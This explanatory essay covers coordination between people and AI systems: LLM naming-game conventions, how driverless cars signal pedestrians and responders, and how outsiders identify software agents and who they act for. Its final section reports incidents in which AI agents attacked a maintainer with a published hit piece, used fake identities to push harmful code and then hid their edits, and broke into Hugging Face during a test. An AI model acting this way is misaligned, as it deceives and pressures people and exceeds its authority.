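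Among people, about a fifth of messages in real pairs contained wording the partners shared, while artificial pairs shared almost none. With GPT-5, the figure was 98% in both real and artificial pairs. Wang and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 succeeds without forming pacts with a particular partner.

However, GPT-5's messages were about eight times as long as people's, so any two messages would nearly always share something. With scores at 98%, real pairs had almost no room to score higher than artificial ones. Each tangram also came up only 1.72 times per game on average, compared with 3.93 in people's games, because the program ended a game as soon as a model gave away the answer. The brief names that GPT-5's copies produced in Jones's second experiment would allow a fairer test, since if unconnected pairs all said "leaping dancer", that would show a common habit rather than a convention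 they had formed.

None of these picture experiments used a model released in 2026. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 all have successors, which may do better.

### Conventions in groups of models

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) studied larger groups in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, published in Science Advances. Their groups usually consisted of 24 copies of one model. In each game, two randomly paired agents each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents could see only their own last five games, and the prompt didn't mention a group. The whole group still settled on one letter with all four models tested (Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama, all from 2023 or 2024).

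Some letters became the group's convention more often than others, even when individual agents had no initial preference. With only Q and M on the list, Llama 3.1 agents began by choosing each about half the time. An agent that had failed with Q and then with M chose M next in 55% of cases, but an agent that had failed with M and then with Q chose Q next in only 15%. These rates would be equal if the model treated the letters alike. Differences like this pushed groups towards M.

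The researchers then took groups that had already settled on a letter and added a committed minority, meaning agents that always chose the rival letter. In experiments with people, a committed minority can overturn a convention once it makes up about 25% of the group. With language models, the share needed ranged from 2%, or one agent in 48, to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. Llama 3.1 groups that began with Q switched to M without any committed agents.

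Barrie and Törnberg (2025) objected in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* that the models may have been reproducing published experiments from their training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) argues that agents could converge only by adapting to the choices they encountered during the game.

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) reran the game with newer open-weight models. At first, every agent saw the names in the same order. When he gave each agent its own order, groups using seven of the eight models took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long to agree, and groups using the eighth no longer agreed reliably. Much of the quick agreement had therefore come from shared habits, though most groups could still coordinate without them.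 Ashery and colleagues had already shuffled their lists, so this problem doesn't affect their result.

### Joining such a group

These naming games had no human players, but the results suggest what a person who joined later would face. The person would have to watch the group itself to learn its convention. Testing one fresh agent might not reveal it, because the preference for M appeared only after agents had played with one another. One person who kept using a different name among 24 agents would make up 4% of the group, which might be enough to change some conventions but far too small a share to change others. A few committed agents could also overturn a convention that the person had just learned.

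In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) put people and agents in the same groups of 24. The agents used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Everyone described the same tangram 40 times. Each time, they had a random partner, and after describing the tangram they saw the partner's description and a score for how similar the two descriptions were.

| Share of agents in the group | Similarity of the final descriptions |
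|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 |
| 12.5% | 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0.59 |
| 75% | 0.73 |

When agents made up at least one third of the group, people moved towards the agents' wording more than the agents moved towards theirs. The group's vocabulary included "rabbit" and "sit" when 12.5% of its members were agents, but consisted mainly of words such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical" when 75% were.

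The condition with the fewest agents had three, and the one with the most agents had six people, so each condition seems to have been a single group, and some of the differences may be due to chance. There was also only one tangram, so a description didn't have to distinguish it from anything else. People could match the agents' descriptions by copying their words, which would not have been enough in the game that Jones and colleagues used. Participants in the condition with 75% agents agreed less with the final description than those in the condition with 12.5%, although the descriptions had become about equally similar in both.

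## How do people read driverless cars on public roads?

Players in the tangram games could describe what they meant, and they saw the right answer after each round. But two strangers who reach a junction together have a second or two to settle who goes first, and they do it mostly through movement. A driver who means to let someone cross slows earlier than necessary and stops a few metres short. A driver who wants to go next edges forward. A pedestrian who isn't going to cross may step back from the kerb to show it.

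*Designing Motion* (Brown, Laurier and Vinkhuyzen, 2022) uses video recordings from India, Spain, France, Chile and the United States to study how road users communicate through movement. *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* (Brown, 2024) lists five elements of these movements: gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping. Road users combine them to make and accept offers, ask for something or show that they are in a hurry. For example, a driver in a slow queue can let a gap open in front of a side street, and a driver waiting there accepts the offer by pulling out. If the waiting driver hesitates, the first driver may close the gap, and both will understand that the offer has lapsed.

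### How braking shows that a car will yield

The time a car would take to reach a pedestrian at its current speed is its distance divided by its speed. Researchers call this time τ (tau). Its rate of change shows whether the car is braking hard enough to stop:

rate of change of τ = −1 + distance × braking / speed²

At a constant speed, τ falls by one second every second, so the rate is −1. A car that brakes just hard enough to stop where the pedestrian is standing has a rate of −0.5. Above −0.5, it will stop short. Here are the figures for a car that is 40 metres away and travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h):

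| Braking, in m/s² | Rate of change of τ | What happens if the braking stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | The car passes the pedestrian after 4 seconds |
| 0.5 | −0.8 | It passes at about 28 km/h |
| 1.25 | −0.5 | It stops exactly where the pedestrian is |
| 2 | −0.2 | It stops 15 metres short |

*Optimal Behavior Planning for Implicit Communication using a Probabilistic Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction Model* (2025) uses the highest rate a car reaches to measure how much its movement conveys. In its model, a car must brake very noticeably to encourage a pedestrian to cross when the time gap is fairly small, because the pedestrian could reasonably decide either way. As the gap grows, people become more likely to cross anyway, and with a very large gap the car doesn't need to signal.

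A car programmed for smooth, efficient braking would stay close to −0.5, where pedestrians have the most trouble telling whether it will stop in time. Braking harder at first makes the ride slightly slower and less comfortable, but pedestrians can tell sooner that the car is going to stop, much as the curved reach helps people tell sooner what a robot arm is reaching for.

### A stop that was not an offer

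Companies rarely publish recordings of how their cars behave in such moments. *The Halting Problem* (2023), by Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen, therefore analyses 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos that enthusiasts filmed while trying out self-driving cars. *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (University of Copenhagen, 2023) describes one encounter from the study, on a residential street in the United States. The table's second and third columns are an interpretation of what each side could have worked out at each moment.

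| What happened | What the family could infer | What the software needed to infer |
|---|---|---|
| A family of four stands at the kerb, where there is no marked crossing. | An approaching driver may or may not stop. | Whether they want to cross or are just standing there |
| The car slows. | The driver has seen them and may be offering to stop. | That slowing looks like an offer |
| The two adults wave the car on. | They have declined, so the driver should now speed up. | That this wave means "go", not "stop" or "hello" |
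| The car stops next to them and stays there for 11 seconds. | The driver insists on letting them cross. | That each second at a standstill makes the offer look firmer |
| The family starts to walk, and the car starts to move. | The driver has changed their mind or isn't looking, so they jump back. | That the family has accepted the offer after all |
| The passenger opens a window and shouts, "Sorry, self-driving car!" | There was no driver, and perhaps no offer. | Nothing it could still use |

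The family's reasoning was sound, since a human driver who didn't intend to yield would hardly wait beside four people for 11 seconds after they had waved. The video can't show why the car moved when it did. It may have moved because the people had stood still for long enough, in which case their politeness set it off. Brown thinks the car stopped to avoid hitting pedestrians, then drove at them because it didn't understand their signals.

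According to Brown, the driverless cars in the recordings most often responded to an unusual situation by stopping. They stopped in front of other traffic because a driver was slow to enter a junction or a traffic cone was slightly out of place. Other road users who see a stationary car look for a reason, even though its designers may regard stopping as the neutral choice. The car may be yielding, letting someone out or broken down, and each calls for a different response.

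The same confusion arises indoors. *Walking with Robots* (2026) describes a cleaning robot that met two groups of passengers crossing an airport hall. If it had kept going, it would probably have been out of their way by the time they reached it. Instead, it stopped in the middle of their path, and they couldn't tell whether it was giving way or stuck. When it started moving again, its direction conflicted with theirs.

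Four-way stops are especially hard for driverless cars. At these American junctions, every driver must stop, and the first to arrive goes first. Brown explains in Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026) that self-driving cars take a very long time to decide. When one moves, another driver has sometimes given up waiting and moved too, so the self-driving car stops again. The best pairs in Yang and colleagues' screen game, by contrast, made the outcome clear early.

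Hannah Pelikan, a researcher at Linköping University who filmed self-driving shuttle buses, says in the same article that human interaction has no "time-out mode". If people make room for a bus, it should move quickly, because they see a pause for safety as refusing their offer.

These studies show how encounters go wrong, but not how often, because the enthusiasts chose which journeys to film and upload, and the researchers looked for moments of trouble. The cars have also changed since 2023, and in some cases have moved towards the opposite fault.

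### When a polite car becomes assertive

People in San Francisco used to know Waymo's robotaxis as extremely cautious. When one reached a stop sign at the same time as another driver, it would wait, according to the Wall Street Journal article *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025). *Waymo’s driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (electrive, 2025) reports that passengers and other road users complained about cars that stood for minutes behind a badly parked vehicle or hesitated too long when merging.

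SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) reported that by June 2025 Waymo's cars had begun to roll forward at a crossing when a pedestrian had nearly cleared the road. Many human drivers do this too, although the rules technically forbid it. Chris Ludwick, a product manager at Waymo, told Bindley that the company wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive" because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. For instance, they would now cross a double yellow line to get round a stopped delivery lorry. According to WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets*, Waymo also says that assertive cars blend in and are more predictable.

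That may be true for someone who has never encountered a Waymo, but for people used to the old driving style, the change made the cars less predictable at first. Marc Schreiber, a pedestrian whom Bindley interviewed, had just passed the front of a Waymo on a crossing when it started to accelerate. This surprised him, and he concluded that the company had programmed the cars to be more aggressive. If a person had been driving, he would probably have blamed that driver and not changed what he expected of other drivers.

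Most people would need more than one surprise to change what they expect of a driverless car. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver has met Waymos at 50 four-way stops and every one let her go first. If she started with no firm opinion, she can estimate the share that yield as (1 + cars that yielded) / (2 + cars met), which gives 51/52, or 98%. A software update then makes the cars yield only half the time. After ten more encounters, in which five cars yield, her estimate is 56/62, or about 90%. A visitor who has seen only those ten encounters estimates 6/12, or 50%, which is correct. The driver's earlier encounters make her estimate less accurate, and she may not know that there was an update.

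People also draw different conclusions from the same action depending on whether a robotaxi or a human driver does it. A San Francisco resident told Bindley that she rolls through stop signs when it is safe, but doesn't entirely trust a Waymo to judge the risk. She had heard of a Waymo doing this, though the company says its cars are designed to stop fully. In a Michigan Public report (2024), a rider was surprised when his robotaxi signalled a left turn and then didn't take it. He said that he does this all the time himself, but that a robot should be perfect. That belief would be more dangerous for a driver waiting to pull out than it was for the rider, because a driver who thinks robots never signal by mistake has no reason to wait and see whether the car turns.

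These reports come from a handful of residents, so they can't settle whether people now predict Waymo's cars better or worse than before. Crash statistics can't settle it either, because they leave out cases where someone misreads a car but no crash follows. The car might brake in time, or the person might jump back, as the family at the kerb did. The statistics are still good evidence of safety. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers, according to Streetsblog, while Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* puts the reduction at roughly 65%.

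### At an emergency scene

Around a fire or a serious accident, instructions from whoever is in charge override ordinary traffic rules. A police officer may wave cars through a red light or raise a palm to stop them at a green one. Flares and cones close a lane that the map shows as open. Human drivers can usually work out what is going on, even if they have never seen that arrangement of vehicles.

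On 8 July 2026, the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026), wrote to the developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of interference with first responders. Over several months, cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and cones. The agency rejected the idea that these were rare "edge cases" and promised to meet developers by the end of the month to hear their solutions.

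Some of these failures are about perception. Engadget reports that Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, recalled more than a hundred vehicles in July 2026 because they couldn't identify smoke. Other failures are about understanding what signals mean. In FOX 7 Austin's *Austin first responders raise concerns about self-driving vehicles*, responders complain that the cars don't understand hand signals. Matt Holmes, a battalion chief in the fire department, said the department had offered to set up hoses and junctions for Waymo to practise with, but that the company had not taken up the offer.

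The city also showed a video of a Waymo that blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. When an incident will draw many responders, Austin emails the companies to ask them to keep their cars at least 1,000 feet (about 300 metres) away for an hour or more. Waymo says its own exclusion zones for major events now match or exceed this. Exclusion zones are sensible because the car doesn't have to interpret anything, but they can't help at a crash that happened a minute ago.

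Emergency responders have to interpret the cars too. If one stops across a fire engine's path, the crew needs to know how to immobilise it, open its doors and reach the company's remote staff. *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic emergency service calls*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, quotes Tom Dwiggins, the fire chief of a Phoenix suburb, who wants "one standard approach across the board". He says that firefighters with a four-minute response time won't look up which company and model they are dealing with.

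He is asking for a convention in Lewis's sense. Such conventions can arise on their own when a mismatch hurts everyone who uses them. Here, a mismatch mostly hurts firefighters, so the companies have less reason to agree on a convention. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, says in the same report that when someone else takes on a responsibility, the company loses much of its incentive to act.

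A blackout in San Francisco in December 2025 left Waymos standing in the streets, where some blocked first responders, and more than 60 had to be moved. Passengers who fall asleep also lead to emergency calls. A taxi driver would shake the passenger, but Waymo's remote staff can only speak through the car's speakers and look through its cameras. If the staff can't tell whether the passenger is breathing, Austin's dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack. The city recorded 99 calls about sleeping passengers in Waymo's first nine months there, and only about 3% of such calls end with a trip to hospital.

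Texas introduced new rules after driverless cars blocked emergency responders. Operators will need a licence and an emergency response plan, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). Streetsblog published a proposal that goes further, calling for regulators to test what a car does when ordinary rules conflict with emergency directions, and for a plain statement of how robotaxis behave around responders, school buses and cyclists. FireRescue1's *Survey asks fire, EMS and police* (2026) reported in November that UC Berkeley researchers are asking fire, ambulance and police crews about their experience, which may soon be better documented as a result.

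### When robotaxis meet each other

Robotaxis now also have to deal with robotaxis from other companies, though the evidence on these encounters is still anecdotal. *First Robotaxi Triell* (Herger, 2026), a blog post from October, includes a video by passers-by of a Zoox, a Waymo and a Tesla Cybercab facing one another. Herger suggests that robotaxis learned to cope with erratic human drivers and now meet machines that are erratic in a different way. The post doesn't include how the stand-off ended or how long it lasted, so it shows only that such stand-offs happen.

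There are reasons to expect standoffs between driverless cars from different companies. AI agents trained separately to play Hanabi, a cooperative card game, did badly together because each training run had produced its own signalling conventions. Two companies' cars may similarly wait for different movements from the other car before they go. If each car also stops when it can't predict what the other will do, both will stop. Manufacturers could agree on a radio message that settles who goes first, but a cyclist at the same junction wouldn't receive it.

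### Should a driverless car drive like a person?

Waymo thinks its cars should fit in with human traffic. People already know how to read human driving, so they don't need instruction. *Uncertainty on Display* (2025) cites earlier work suggesting that pedestrians judge a vehicle's intentions mainly from its movement. Brown's five elements are meant to help designers make cars move in ways that other road users will understand.

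Driving like a person does not always make a car easy to read. Going promptly when it is the car's turn is human and also makes its intention clear. Human drivers also roll forward while someone is still on the crossing, but a car that does this leaves the pedestrian unsure whether it will keep waiting. People have many other habits that hide their intentions, such as turning without indicating, and a car that copied them would be harder to read.

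Human-like movement may also lead people to expect human abilities. Someone who sees a car take its turn like an experienced driver will probably assume it would also understand a wave. Drivers can clear up a misunderstanding with a gesture, a glance or the horn, and Brown points out that driverless cars lacked these signals. So some designers want to give the cars signals of their own.

### Displays that announce what the car will do

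An external human-machine interface, or eHMI, is a display on the outside of a car. It may show words, symbols or a band of light that changes when the car is going to yield. *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* (2025) reports that in earlier studies, these displays helped pedestrians understand that a car was yielding, especially when it was moving slowly or its intention was unclear. Pedestrians also started to cross sooner.

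People learn least from a car's movement in those situations. *Uncertainty on Display* tested a related case, in which the car communicated how confident it was either with an explicit message or only through its movement. Participants consistently understood the messages, but found the movement harder to interpret when the car's confidence was low, probably because it braked irregularly. The researchers think pedestrians may still base their judgements on movement, even though it is less intuitive. If the message and the movement conflict, people may therefore act on the movement, even when the message is clear.

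Timing also limits what a display can add. Some pedestrians begin to look at the windscreen when the car is about 25 metres away, according to a study in the same 2025 review, although others want information earlier. At 50 km/h, a car covers 25 metres in 1.8 seconds. It needs 32 metres to stop if it brakes at 3 m/s², so a car that is going to stop must start slowing down before those pedestrians look for a message.

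People also have to learn what the message means. Braking makes sense to anyone who knows that cars take time to stop, but a pulsing light, like a flash of the headlights, could equally mean "I am waiting for you" or "I am about to move", and two manufacturers could give the same light opposite meanings. Words avoid part of this problem for people who know the language and can read them from where they are.

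A third difficulty is that everyone can see the display, whoever it is meant for. If a car stops for a cyclist and shows that it is yielding, a pedestrian on the other side may think the message is for her. *Hello, is it me you're stopping for?* (Lee, Sidorov and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on an ambiguous crossing. *eHMI for All* (2026) uses virtual reality to study how displays affect pedestrians, cyclists and drivers, who may all see the same light but need different information.

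The risk is greater on a road with several lanes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pedestrian has to cross in front of two cars, each with an independent 80% chance of yielding. The chance that both yield is 64%. If a display on the nearer car raises that car's probability to 99%, the chance that both yield rises to 79%. But if the display draws her attention away from the second car and she applies its message to the whole road, she will think the risk that a car won't yield is 1% when it is 21%, even though the display was accurate. *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (2026) uses eye tracking in a virtual reality experiment to examine how displays interfere with pedestrians' behaviour on multi-lane streets.

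If every car had a display, the pedestrian would have to read several messages at once, some of them meant for other people. She would also have less reason to check each car's speed once the displays had been right for months. Suppose a display wrongly announces a stop once in 1,000 encounters, and checking the car's speed catches nine in ten of these errors. A pedestrian who no longer checks will be misled once in 1,000 encounters instead of once in 10,000.

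### Lamps that mark automated driving

A marker lamp conveys much less, since it shows that software is driving but not what the car will do next. Mercedes cars with DRIVE PILOT, a system that drives by itself under certain conditions, show steady turquoise lights at the front, at the rear and in the side mirrors while the system is on. Mercedes-Benz says this lets the police see whether the person at the wheel is allowed to do something else. The lights also help other road users, because when the car is driving itself, a driver looking at a phone has not necessarily failed to notice them.

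It can help a pedestrian to know whether a car is driverless, even without a message about whether it will yield. In the third section's invented example, early slowing meant an 80% chance that a human driver would yield, but only a 57% chance that a driverless car would. If 30% of cars are driverless and look like the rest, early slowing means a 71% chance overall, so a pedestrian who wants to be at least 75% sure must wait for every car. With marker lamps, she could cross in front of human drivers who slow early and wait only for the driverless cars. But she would have to know what turquoise means and how driverless cars behave, and an update can change their behaviour. Some people might also use the lamps to pick out cars they expect to give way.

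Mercedes-Benz argues that turquoise is hard to confuse with the colours already used on vehicles, and that numerous studies found it the best choice for automated driving. The company has an interest in this claim because it wants turquoise to become the standard. It has support from SAE International, an engineering body, whose recommended practice *Automated Driving System (ADS) Marker Lamp* (first published in 2019, latest revision 2025) describes turquoise lamps. Carmakers don't have to follow the recommendation.

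The law on these lamps has changed slowly. In January 2024, California Highway Patrol's *Mercedes-Benz Blue-Green Marker Lamps* announced an experimental permit that exempts cars fitted with them from two sections of the state's Vehicle Code. The permit's stated purpose is to study how other road users respond to the lamps. Motor1's *Mercedes' New Automated Driving Indicator Lights Are Genius* reports that the California permit covered test vehicles for an initial two years, so it would have needed renewal around the start of 2026. Nevada's permit covers production vehicles of the 2026 model year and stays valid until the state changes its law.

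A United Nations road safety forum recommends that highly automated vehicles signal their status and intentions clearly and consistently to other road users, according to Stanford CIS, a law school research centre. Another UN forum, which sets vehicle regulations, is still considering the question. At least one Chinese developer already uses lamps of a similar colour.

If the car had shown a turquoise lamp, the family at the kerb would have known from the start what they learned only when the passenger shouted. They might then have put less trust in the 11-second stop, but they still would not have known whether the car would stay stopped.

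## How can people tell what a software agent is doing and for whom?

A pedestrian confused by a driverless car can still see where it is, how fast it is going and whether it is braking. A software agent has no body to watch, so people who share a code repository or a website with one see only results, such as a change to the code, a completed form, a message or several thousand page requests in a minute. They have to work out from these results whether an AI agent was responsible, whom it was acting for, what that person had allowed it to do and what it was trying to achieve.

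### One unrequested contribution

Many open-source projects accept changes from strangers. A contributor copies the code, edits it, records each set of edits as a "commit", and opens a "pull request" to ask the project's maintainers to adopt the changes. Suppose the maintainer of a small library for handling dates gets an unsolicited pull request from an account she doesn't know. It makes one function slightly faster and passes all her tests. Her view of it will depend on four things she can't see.

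| What she doesn't know | One possibility | Another possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it? | A student spent a weekend on it, so a patient review may win the project a regular contributor. | An agent wrote it in two minutes, so a patient review may teach nobody anything. |
| For whom? | A company that uses the library and will still need it next year | Someone trying out a new agent, who may switch it off tomorrow |
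| With what authority? | The company's engineers approved the change and can answer questions about it. | The agent picked the project itself, and no person has read the code. |
| For what purpose? | To make the function faster | To earn the account a good name before it sends something harmful |

The code is the same in every case. She can measure whether the function is faster, but she can't test whether anyone will repair it if it breaks in March. A human stranger's effort would suggest that they care about the project, but an agent's work may have taken almost no effort. An agent acting for a known company, with its engineers' approval, may still be a safer contributor than an anonymous person, so the first question isn't always the most important.

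### Marks on commits

Programmers already had a way to credit more than one author. A commit message can end with "trailers", which are lines in a fixed format. GitHub, a site that hosts code, displays anyone named in a "Co-authored-by" trailer as an author. Some coding agents now add their own names this way.

*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) searched author and co-author fields for the names of three coding agents, Claude, Cursor and Copilot, and found 48,563 commits in 1,219 repositories. The mark is therefore in wide use, but the count can't show what share of agents' work carries it, because the search treats every unmarked commit as human. (Taken by itself, the search would also count a human developer called Claude.)

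Many developers mention AI without saying what it did. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) examined 14,300 commits from 7,393 repositories, made between January 2023 and December 2025. Developers often named AI tools but rarely stated that AI had written part of the code, and habits differed sharply between tools and communities. *Visible Adoption, Untracked Contribution* (2026), which studies students' projects, calls naming a tool "disclosure" and stating that AI wrote part of the code "attribution". A student who writes "I used ChatGPT" in a project's introductory file has disclosed the tool, but readers still don't know whether it wrote the motor controls or corrected the spelling.

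A maintainer can infer little from the absence of a mark showing that an agent wrote a contribution, unless nearly every agent uses one. In a hypothetical project, agents write 30% of the contributions she receives, and people never add the mark.

| Share of agents' contributions that carry the mark | Chance that an unmarked contribution came from an agent |
|---|---|
| 10% | 28% |
| 60% | 15% |
| 95% | 2% |

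At 60%, for example, the chance is 0.3 × 0.4 / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7), or about 15%. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies how to detect agents' commits when the signature is absent, which is the problem she has in the first two rows.

Choosing a format is a coordination problem in Lewis's sense, since "Co-authored-by" and "Assisted-by" would work equally well if everyone used the same one. Adding a mark at all is closer to what Bicchieri calls a social norm, because a contributor who expects marked work to be received less favourably may gain by leaving the mark out.

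### Rules that projects write for agents

Some projects have therefore written rules. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) found that these projects commonly recommend naming the tool, stating how much it contributed and adding a trailer. One project, picoclaw, requires every contributor to choose one of three levels: fully AI-generated, mostly AI-generated or mostly human-written. The third level covers work done with AI suggestions as well as work done without AI, so an honest label doesn't show that a person worked alone. The first level assumes that a contributor has reviewed the code, so an agent working unsupervised has no truthful choice.

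Terraform, a tool for managing computer infrastructure, asks agents to identify themselves in the pull request title "for expedited processing". This gives them a reason to disclose what they are, although the faster decision may be a rejection. It is unclear how closely contributors follow any of these rules, and the study leaves that question to future research.

Projects can also instruct agents directly through files, often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. An agent reads the file before it starts work and learns, for instance, how to run the tests, which folders to leave alone and how to label its commits. These files do for agents roughly what the published conventions of hanab.live do for new Hanabi players. An outsider can't conclude much from finding an agent's file, however, because, as *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* points out, its presence doesn't mean that the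 agent made any of the commits.

### Names and signatures on web requests

Since 1994, websites have had a convention for telling crawlers (programs that collect pages automatically) which pages they may fetch. A site can publish a file called robots.txt with rules for particular crawlers. Each crawler sends a "user-agent" name with its requests, so the site's owner can write one rule for a search engine and another for a company that gathers text to train AI. But a crawler can ignore the file or send a false name.

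The file also suits crawlers better than agents that do tasks for individual people. An agent that books a train ticket visits a few pages once, for one person, and may use an ordinary browser that sends its usual name. In that case, the visit looks to the railway company like a human customer's, apart from the very fast typing.

A cryptographic signature makes the name harder to fake. The agent's operator keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. The agent signs parts of each request, such as the address and the time, with the private key, and the website checks the signature with the public key. The check fails if somebody without the private key made the signature, or if anyone altered the signed parts afterwards. An internet standard published in 2024 sets out how to sign web requests this way.

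A valid signature shows which key holder sent a request. If an agent contacts a railway company and the key belongs to the company that runs the agent, the railway company still doesn't know which customer the agent is acting for, how much it may spend or whether it is buying one ticket or testing prices for a competitor.

### Identifiers and activity logs

An agent would need to carry more information for people to answer those questions. In guidelines on the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2026) suggests that digital identity wallets could hold electronic statements that verify an agent's identity, attributes and authorisations. The railway company could then check that a named customer had authorised the agent to spend up to €80 on her behalf. The maintainer could check that a company had authorised its agent to propose changes, but not to agree to licence terms.

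People can use an identifier to find out who should answer for an agent, and an activity log to find out what the agent did. A useful log would record the instructions the agent received, each action and its time, and any step a person approved beforehand. If the faster date function later proved faulty, the log could show whether an engineer had read it before the agent sent it. The log would also need to link agents to one another, since one agent can pass work to another that may have no direct instructions from any person.

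### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The Act doesn't use the word "agent", as Conventus Law pointed out when the guidelines on Article 50 were still a draft, but the guidelines do, and they name coding agents among the systems covered. They require an agent to disclose both that it is artificial and whom it is acting for. If a provider can't know in advance whether its agent will interact with people, the agent should disclose itself wherever such contact is reasonably likely.

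The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* lists source code among the outputs that don't need a machine-readable mark, so the faster function in the pull request can arrive unmarked. But if an agent opens the pull request and answers the maintainer's comments, it is interacting with her and must disclose that it is an AI. If a developer properly reviews the agent's code and submits it himself, he is the one interacting with her, and the disclosure duty doesn't seem to apply.

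People must also be able to notice and understand the disclosure. Hidden metadata alone isn't enough, and neither is an ambiguous hint. A co-author line that GitHub displays would probably come closer to meeting this requirement, but it doesn't name the person behind the agent. Providers needn't disclose what is already obvious, as with a coding assistant available only to professional developers. That exception would rarely apply to an agent that writes to strangers, because the Commission limits it to cases that leave almost no doubt.

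National authorities can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for breaching Article 50. The guidelines, by contrast, are not legally binding, according to Seyfarth's *European Commission Press Release* (2026), a law firm's summary. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, states that they would apply only after formal adoption, once all the translations were ready. More than 180 organisations have signed a related code of practice, but it deals with marking AI-generated content, so signing it is not a promise about how an agent will introduce itself.

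The duty falls on providers, meaning those who develop a system and put it on the market or into service under their own name. The provider is easy to identify for a company's product, but harder when someone at home assembles an agent from open-source software and several companies' models. A much narrower California law, in force since 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. An unrequested code contribution normally does neither.

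### What outsiders saw in three incidents

In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun sent a pull request to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. It offered a small speed improvement in response to a task labelled "Good first issue". Projects usually put this label on easy tasks that newcomers can learn from, but an agent that takes the label literally sees only an easy task. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the contribution. The account then posted a link to an article it had published accusing him of prejudice.

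Outsiders could tell quite easily that they were dealing with an agent. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) thought the code was clearly AI-generated, and noticed that the profile had the kind of crustacean emoji associated with OpenClaw, a program for running agents. According to Mossdorf, in *WTF*, Shambaugh mentioned a further clue from the account's website when he closed the request. He also cited a rule that contributions must come from people, according to a press summary in the AI Incident Database. But nobody could see who was running the agent or whether that person had ordered the attack.

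*An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on The Shamblog, describes Shambaugh's investigation of the account that published an attack on him. Its public activity showed that it had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the attack eight hours in. This is good evidence that software was at work, since a person would have slept. It is much weaker evidence that the agent chose to attack him, because an operator could have sent it one short instruction at any time without disturbing the pattern. The agent's own statements did not settle the question, since it wrote that its operator had since told it not to waste effort on arguments, but also that it had deployed itself and given itself this advice.

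The operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack. They described a "social experiment" in which the agent was to find and fix bugs in scientific software with very little supervision. When it reported comments on its work, they usually told it to reply without asking them. They said they had neither ordered the article nor read it before the agent published it. In The Shamblog, Shambaugh, the target of the attack, gives his own estimates of a 75% chance that the agent acted alone, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an agent. He had no logs of the agent's activity outside GitHub, and the operator had switched between several companies' models so that no single company saw everything the agent was doing.

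Accounts that appear to belong to different people may all be run by one agent. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was giving agents a security exercise with internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project and used several invented identities to press a maintainer to approve it. When somebody publicly challenged the contribution, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

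False supporters are persuasive because people treat each endorsement as separate evidence. Suppose the maintainer thinks a contribution is equally likely to be sound or harmful, and that a stranger is three times as likely to endorse a sound contribution as a harmful one. Three independent endorsements would raise the odds that it is sound from even to 27 to 1. If the contributor wrote all three, the odds should stay even. In this case, the maintainer didn't need to work out who was behind the accounts, because the code itself gave enough reason to refuse. A member of the public also suspected that the code was malicious and opened it only in a secure, isolated environment.

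Unlike those outsiders, AISI could see from its records that a single agent controlled the identities and was trying to solve the exercise. Even with the records, it is uncertain how far the agent recognised that it was acting against real people, according to the technical paper that Willison quotes. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. AISI had deliberately switched off some safety filters, and some tasks contained mistakes, so these figures don't show how often agents would behave this way in ordinary use.

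The agents' purpose was the hardest thing to infer in the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing agents' hacking skills when about 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face's systems. An outsider who knew about the test would probably have assumed that the agents wanted to steal its answers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that they seemed chiefly to want to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

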